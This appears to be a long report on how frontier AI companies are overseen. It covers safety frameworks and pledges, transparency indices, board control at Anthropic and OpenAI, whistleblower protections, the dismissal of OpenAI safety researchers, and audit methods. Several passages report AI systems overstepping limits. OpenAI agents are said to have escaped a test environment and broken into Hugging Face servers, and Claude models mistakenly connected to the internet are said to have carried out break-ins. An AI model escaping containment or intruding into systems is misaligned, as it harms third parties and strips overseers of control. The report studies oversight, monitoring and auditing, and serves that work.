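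The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

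Other revisions made the policies stricter. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and tightened its security against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed both changes. It also noted that the company had not said who could block a release or what would happen if its teams disagreed, and would involve outsiders only "as needed".

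OpenAI's framework slowed its work that summer. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

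This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does, though it comes from OpenAI itself. The company also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for slowing down. Some of what OpenAI has published since would be simple to test. For example, an auditor could time a mechanism it described in November that, within 35 seconds of an instruction, stops research models from producing output, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

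### What system cards and risk reports contain

A system card typically covers which dangerous abilities the company tested for, how the model scored, how often it misbehaved and what safeguards the company added. Brundage and colleagues found that methods and evaluators' names were missing, and readers may also not know who decided what to include. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it publishes excerpts from outside testers' reports but has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Another company said it had commissioned outside tests but preferred not to name the testers.

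Anthropic's risk reports go further, because the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk that remains despite its protections. Under its policy, each report must also describe that risk, the threats the company considered, the evidence about what its models can do and the protections in place. The company has to report noteworthy changes in its safety practices since the previous report and any goals it missed. If it argues that a risk is tolerable partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must compare itself with them. The board has to approve each report.

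Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to avoid helping people who want to cause harm. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people could notice a misleading redaction. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's leadership and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold, although the trust that elects most of its board can also ask for a review. METR has reviewed several reports for which outside review was not required.

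System cards have a larger gap, because companies publish them when they release a model. A company may first use a model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, and it need not publish a card for a model it never releases. Unreleased models still pose risks, because thieves can steal them and they may have more access to the company's systems than any customer would give them. OpenAI, for example, restricted and monitored Astra for weeks before the public could use it, and outsiders knew about this because OpenAI chose to announce it.

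Anthropic's 30-day clause and its risk reports partly fill this gap, but they cover an internal model only once the company has judged it significantly riskier than the models already discussed. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with such models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely.

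### What the indices measure

Several groups have tried to measure how much companies disclose and how well they keep their promises. Since 2023, Stanford researchers have scored developers on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) summarises the latest edition, in which 13 companies averaged 41 points, 17 fewer than a year earlier and only 4 more than in 2023.

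Companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, because the researchers also replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each, which pulled the average down. The harder test is a less convincing explanation for Meta's fall from 60 to 31, which Stanford HAI reports. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the ranking, found five leading developers in the middle. It suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

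The index scores companies on how much they disclose, so a company could get a point for disclosing a false figure. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about their own models, while the Stanford team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that takes part can point the researchers to information they might have missed.

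The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

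The institute used public documents and its own questionnaire, which only five of the nine companies answered. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the average grades but not the individual ones, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or split between a B and a D. The ranking probably deserves more confidence than the grades, since a company two places higher usually had a clearly better average, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were only 0.01 of a grade point apart.

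*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring whether companies keep their word. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, on matters such as security and testing before release, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

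A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still protect its models, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain commitments to protect model weights, but outsiders can hardly check from public documents whether developers keep them.

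The wording of the commitments also complicated the study, because the first seven signatories had limited theirs to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a strict reading, these commitments did not apply when a company released a model slightly weaker than its best rival's.

### Paperwork and honest firms

One objection to this disclosure is that it rewards good writing and penalises honesty. The Future of Life Institute's index gives this some support, since 14 of its 37 indicators fall under safety frameworks and information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could therefore improve its grade without making any model safer. The institute warns that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

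In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A rival that had set no timetable would have had no delay to admit. Anthropic then extended the permitted interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but it also shows that a company that misses its own deadline can respond by loosening it.

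Companies that publish no safety framework also face criticism. DeepSeek and Mistral failed the institute's section on safety frameworks, and its reviewers told both to publish one. Critics have a stronger case, though, when they can cite a written promise. Google had signed the Seoul commitments, so when it published the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, British lawmakers could accuse it of "failure to honour" a specific undertaking. They also complained that the report lacked real detail about outside tests, according to Fortune (2025). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A promise with a deadline and a list of required contents would have settled much of that argument.

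The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when promises are precise, but public criticism alone has been a weak way to enforce them. Google received a critical letter, and Anthropic lost the trust of some supporters after dropping its pause commitment but still came first in the institute's index five months later.

Companies have more to lose by breaking a promise that is legally binding, which may also make them more careful about what they promise. California now requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI still keeps the practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026) in its *Preparedness Framework*. The GovAI review of Google DeepMind's framework considered this separation unnecessary and welcomed the fact that Google appeared not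 to have copied it. If regulators enforce only the legal document, keeping a company's most ambitious promises will still depend on people inside it.

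## Checks inside the company: boards, internal audit and employees who speak out

A company can break its own safety policy without anyone noticing unless somebody inside is looking and has the standing to object. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to put such people in place. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

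1. The company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
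4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a company uses software to scan the actions of its AI agents for signs of hacking. The engineers who run the scanner belong to the first layer. The internal team might take a sample of last month's test runs and check that the scanner was on for all of them. The outside assessor might plant a fake attack to see whether the scanner catches it. If the scanner missed it, the assessor would tell the board committee, even if the engineers preferred to keep quiet.

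The accord sets no penalties and no standard for the audit, and NDTV Profit (2026) points out that it also leaves open who will choose the auditor. The companies are supposed to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Some of the measures were already in place or promised before the signing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

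### Separating the risk-takers from the checkers

The layers resemble the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes and many banks use. Traders and loan officers form the first line, because they take the risks and have to keep within the bank's limits. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set those limits and monitor whether the first line keeps to them. Internal auditors, the third line, test whether everyone else is doing their job, and they report to a committee of the board so that an executive who dislikes a finding can't suppress it.

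In an AI company, the researchers who train a model and run its monitors would be the first line, and the safety staff who set capability thresholds and decide which tests a model must pass would be the second. The accord's internal team comes closest to the third line, but the separation is incomplete because the team has to make sure problems get fixed as well as find them. Auditors who help to repair a control will later have to judge their own work. The four layers also do not specify who appoints the head of the team and who can dismiss them. In a bank, the board normally approves the chief auditor's appointment and dismissal.

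In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep to the release schedule. The lawmakers were relying on *The New York Times*, so this is a second-hand account. If it is right, people who cared about the schedule also decided whether the checks were good enough. An internal auditor could have taken the same warning straight to the board.

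OpenAI has internal safety bodies, but outsiders struggle to establish even basic facts about them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says that OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all answering to one person. A year earlier, the company had said it was bringing all safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation may bring fresh views, but leaders who will soon need another job in the company have a reason to avoid antagonising colleagues.

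Banks also show that a good organisation chart can achieve little. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. Safety staff at an AI company could easily lack the status to challenge the researchers who build its most profitable models.

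### What a board can and cannot do

Directors have powers that nobody else in a company has. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, a board can dismiss the chief executive, stop a product launch, demand internal documents and hire its own lawyers or technical advisers. But most directors are part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Directors who hear directly from auditors are less likely to be surprised like this.

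Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks that matter most to their company. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead in 2019, because the board appeared to have no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety. An AI company's board that never discussed dangerous behaviour by its models might face a similar suit.

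The legal test is lenient, though. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by setting up no oversight system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. A committee that meets every quarter and keeps minutes will therefore probably protect its members in court, even if it achieves little. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

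Independence from management also doesn't guarantee expertise. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Zico Kolter, who heads OpenAI's safety panel, is a professor of machine learning (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Kolter is better placed to question a technical report, but a committee could also use Narasimhan's experience of running a company that can't sell a product until a regulator has seen the evidence.

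### Who controls the board at Anthropic and OpenAI

How far directors can resist executives and investors depends on who can replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty. It gives directors legal protection if they put safety first, but does little to make them do so.

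Anthropic's October 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and can remove the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to install directors who were willing to. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote, enough to decide who fills the remaining seats. Each founder has one vote on how to cast that 50.1%, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, so Amodei can't direct it alone.

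Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust's control was meant to protect the board from investors, but it has also let an executive help choose the directors who supervise executives.

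OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter heads, can stop a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
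|---|---|---|
| Who can remove directors | The trust can remove the majority it elects. The founders' share decides most votes on the others. | The foundation can remove all of them. |
| Who can remove the chief executive | The board | The board |
| Who chooses the people at the top | The trustees choose their successors. | The foundation's directors choose their successors. |
| Who can amend the structure | Ordinary shareholder votes need the founders' support. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can change. | Charter changes normally need the company's board and shareholders. Two state attorneys general negotiated conditions on the structure. |
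| What an outsider can verify | The share classes, voting rights and directors' names in the public filing | The conditions agreed with the attorneys general, and the directors' names |
| What an outsider cannot see | What the trustees learn about safety, and whether they have ever considered removing a director | What executives show the safety committee, and how its members reach decisions |

Anthropic's trustees are separate from the directors they appoint. When OpenAI's structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so removing that board would have meant removing themselves. However, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

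Both structures could change. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of its shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the new filing, according to Lichtenberg, the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. KSL reports that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Ordinary shareholders would also need longer to replace directors who neglected safety.

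### The board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's board has used the strongest of these powers once. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had full control of the company, and no investor had a seat on the board. On 17 November four directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Victor and Efrati report in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that three senior researchers resigned that night, including the head of a team that evaluated AI risks. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, about 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire the staff. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

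The board's legal authority was never seriously in doubt, and no court overruled its decision. The directors lost because they couldn't run the company without its staff and its main supplier. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk, so the letter doesn't show that 95% of them thought Altman had been candid.

The directors had weakened their position by explaining so little. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives, but the board published no evidence when it acted. Employees had to choose between an unexplained decision and a leader they knew. The evidence might not have persuaded them, but an outside auditor's report on whether executives had given the board accurate information would have been harder to dismiss than the word of four directors.

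The inquiry that followed also had weaknesses. In March 2024 an outside law firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. According to Transformer, *The Washington Post* reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. An inquiry into whether a chief executive misled people needs to hear from those people, who may not speak if he could find out and is about to regain his full authority.

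Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. It has a firm legal right to replace most of the board, and the new directors could dismiss Amodei, but his staff, customers and suppliers could threaten to leave with him. A legal power to remove someone is more effective if the people using it can show others their reasons.

### What employees know

Auditors see the records they ask for during the weeks of an audit, while employees are there all year and know which tests the company planned and then dropped, who asked for a softer sentence in the system card, and which warnings never reached a formal document. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring knew about the gap months before any outside investigator arrived. Employees can also tell an auditor that a record exists, and the auditor may have no other way to learn what to ask for.

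Employees' accounts are limited as evidence because most people in a large company see only their own part of it, and some have grudges or misunderstand decisions made elsewhere. A good auditor would treat an employee's account as a lead and look for documents that support or contradict it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

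Contracts can stop this evidence from getting out. Any firm with trade secrets needs confidentiality agreements, which forbid employees to reveal company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is true and reveals nothing secret. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees rarely criticised OpenAI because they were content or because they had signed the agreement.

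Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. Few people can afford to do that. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the terms. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to federal regulators. American securities law forbids companies to discourage such reports.

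### What the law now protects

OpenAI withdrew its terms under public pressure, but another company could write similar ones. Several governments have since passed or proposed laws that would limit the scope of such terms.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection extends to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 |
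| Who it protects | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, weak security against theft, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger |
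| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Regulators, Congress or the employer |

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for making these reports or using contracts to stop them from reporting. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. This gives the board another source of information that doesn't depend on the executives' goodwill, and a report that accuses an executive doesn't have to go to that executive.

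If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees a great deal because the employer usually holds most of the records.

SB 53 gives strong protection, but only to some workers and for some concerns. It excludes contractors and may exclude a software engineer whose job doesn't involve managing risk, although California's older whistleblower law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who thinks a round of tests was careless may not be able to connect it to harm on that scale.

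An employee can also report a breach of the act itself, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. Precise promises therefore protect employees as well as inform outsiders. If a framework commits the company to run a test before release, an employee who sees the release go ahead without it has reasonable grounds to report a breach, but those grounds are much weaker if the company only "may" run the test.

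The EU's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use it to alert European officials to a breach, but might get little help from European law if their American employer then dismissed them. The federal bill would fill more of the gaps for Americans by covering contractors, allowing reports to Congress and stopping employers from making staff waive their rights or take disputes to private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties, but neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025. It will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

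### The dismissals at OpenAI

None of the three American and European schemes treats a nonprofit evaluator as an ordinary channel for reports. Companies have meanwhile begun asking their staff to work closely with such evaluators. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how unclear the rules could be.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang was a program manager on the safety team. All three had argued publicly for more caution.

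The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages on the Signal app to disappear. They had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

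OpenAI says its investigation found that the fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told KJZZ (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In its public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said it usually kept employment matters private and gave no details of the breach.

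All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

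Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruitment work and never removed it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. The spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with her having access, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

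Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break an information rule while doing authorised work with an assessor, and an employer can enforce a rule mainly against people it finds troublesome. To judge between the accounts, an investigator would need the policy in force at the time, any permission the researchers had, and the findings of the leak inquiry. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work. OpenAI holds nearly all of this information. The use of disappearing messages hurts both sides, because the messages could have confirmed a leak or cleared the researchers.

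SB 53 might protect the researchers for raising concerns inside the company, if those concerns met its conditions. It would probably not protect them for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a government authority or a colleague with power to investigate.

There is a precedent from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had objected to a document he shared with outside researchers for comment, but that the real cause was a security warning he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that most outsiders who discussed the new case believed the researchers. Their suspicion of OpenAI reflects its record and is not evidence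 about what happened in 2026.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from raising concerns. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties, while OpenAI said staff debate safety every day, often harshly. A confidential survey by an outside assessor would be better evidence than either statement. On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

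The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic set out some rules of this kind in October, when it gave METR access to its systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Employees with such a list can tell beforehand which conversations are allowed, and a company that dismissed someone for an allowed conversation would find it harder to claim they had breached policy.

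## How a third-party audit of an AI company works

An auditor needs access to the company, a claim to check, a standard to check it against and a procedure that someone else could repeat. METR's staff at Anthropic can now question employees and use internal tools, but that access alone is not an audit. Brundage and colleagues give the auditor two jobs, which are to verify the company's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Testing what a model can do may provide evidence for an audit, but it covers only part of either job.

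Suppose a company's safety framework forbids anyone, including staff, to use a new version of a model until the safety team has approved the test results. The company made 200 release decisions last year and claims it followed the rule every time. To check this, an auditor has to settle the scope and the standard, get access, gather evidence and draft findings. The company then has a chance to correct errors before the auditor publishes a conclusion, which should have an expiry date or its equivalent.

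### Scope: the company as well as the model

The scope of an audit sets out which risks and which parts of the company the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only entries it didn't cover involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. An audit report should state what the auditor left out and why, because a shortage of money is a less worrying reason than a company's refusal to hand over records.

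The paper's main recommendation on scope is to audit the whole company. An auditor can be right about the model being audited and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible system and treating it as typical. A company may control its public chatbot well while its researchers use a more capable model with wider permissions. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue Anthropic's rate of progress has barely changed, for example, only by leaving out its unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an early attempt to look past public products, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

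Configuration drift occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. This can happen without any change to the model, for example when the company gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or changes which customers it serves. The company, like the auditor, may not notice the change. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, in August 2026. Anthropic had to revise an earlier risk rating as a result.

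Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack in a single chat but help with each step in separate chats, or when other software links the steps together. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported in 2026 happened in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company was testing models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard practice, and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Someone who reviewed the models and the test instructions separately could have missed the danger.

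The last error is mismatched security boundaries. A company might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the servers that store its model weights less secure. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. An audit that covers only the public service may therefore miss the company's most valuable assets. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

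The paper recommends that lead auditors avoid these errors by combining evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. The governance evidence affects how much they can trust the other evidence. For example, an auditor should be more sceptical of a safety document if the people who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

### Choosing a standard

A standard defines what counts as passing or failing an audit. It can come from a law, an industry standard, good practice elsewhere or the company's own promises. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit. Auditors therefore depend heavily, for now, on companies' own promises.

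The auditor has to interpret even the imaginary company's rule, deciding whether a small update counts as a new version and whether an approval that arrives an hour after release is a breach. The auditor should settle such questions before looking at the files. Scientists call this pre-registration. They write down the question, the measurements and the criteria for success before they see any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do the same, and to choose their own measurements instead of repeating the company's preferred tests. They also want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up.

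### Access to the model and to the company

An auditor can find out whether the safety team approved each release mainly from documents and interviews, but also needs access to the model to find out whether the team's tests were any good. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access.

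With black-box access, an auditor can ask the model questions and read its answers. Some companies also show the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which helps to distinguish a model that can't do something from one that won't. The auditor can also be given a variant with few safeguards. But rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

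Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The auditor could use these probabilities to work out how likely a particular dangerous answer is, without waiting for the model to produce it. Some arrangements also include activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a question, which can help an auditor find weaknesses that don't show in the answers alone.

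White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model and train it further. If an auditor suspects that a model has a hidden ability, a little extra training on similar tasks might reveal it. Researchers draw the boundaries between the three kinds of access differently. Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores behind next-word probabilities in their lowest level of audit, which they call black-box, while Charnock and colleagues class the probabilities as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do, since the label alone may mislead.

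Time and information matter as much as depth. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days, enough to design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong. With more time and information, an auditor can also find out whether an alarmingly high score came from a faulty test, and correct the result.

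Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a version that never refuses could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cites this risk as its reason for not sharing its models' architecture with METR. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the British institute have tried it, but only on small systems outside normal use.

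If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### Gathering evidence and sampling

At the imaginary company, the auditor would compare approval forms with records of when each model version went into use, then ask the people involved what happened. The auditor might rerun some of the safety team's tests to see whether the results are the same. The auditor should also check that the tested model is the one in use, by comparing statistical patterns in their answers. The company's written assurances are weaker evidence than records the auditor has examined directly.

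Checking all 200 decisions might take too long, so suppose the auditor examines 30 at random, and that 10 of the 200 skipped the required approval. The auditor finds nothing only if all 10 are among the 170 decisions left unexamined. The chance of that is 170/200 for the first, 169/199 for the second if the first escaped, and so on:

170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

Sampling works well for detecting widespread carelessness but poorly for detecting a single concealed breach. If 10 of a company's 200 decisions were improper, an auditor who examines 30 of the files at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If only one decision was improper, the chance falls to 30/200, or 15%. To have a 95% chance of finding that one decision, the auditor would need to examine 190 files, compared with 51 when there are 10 improper decisions.

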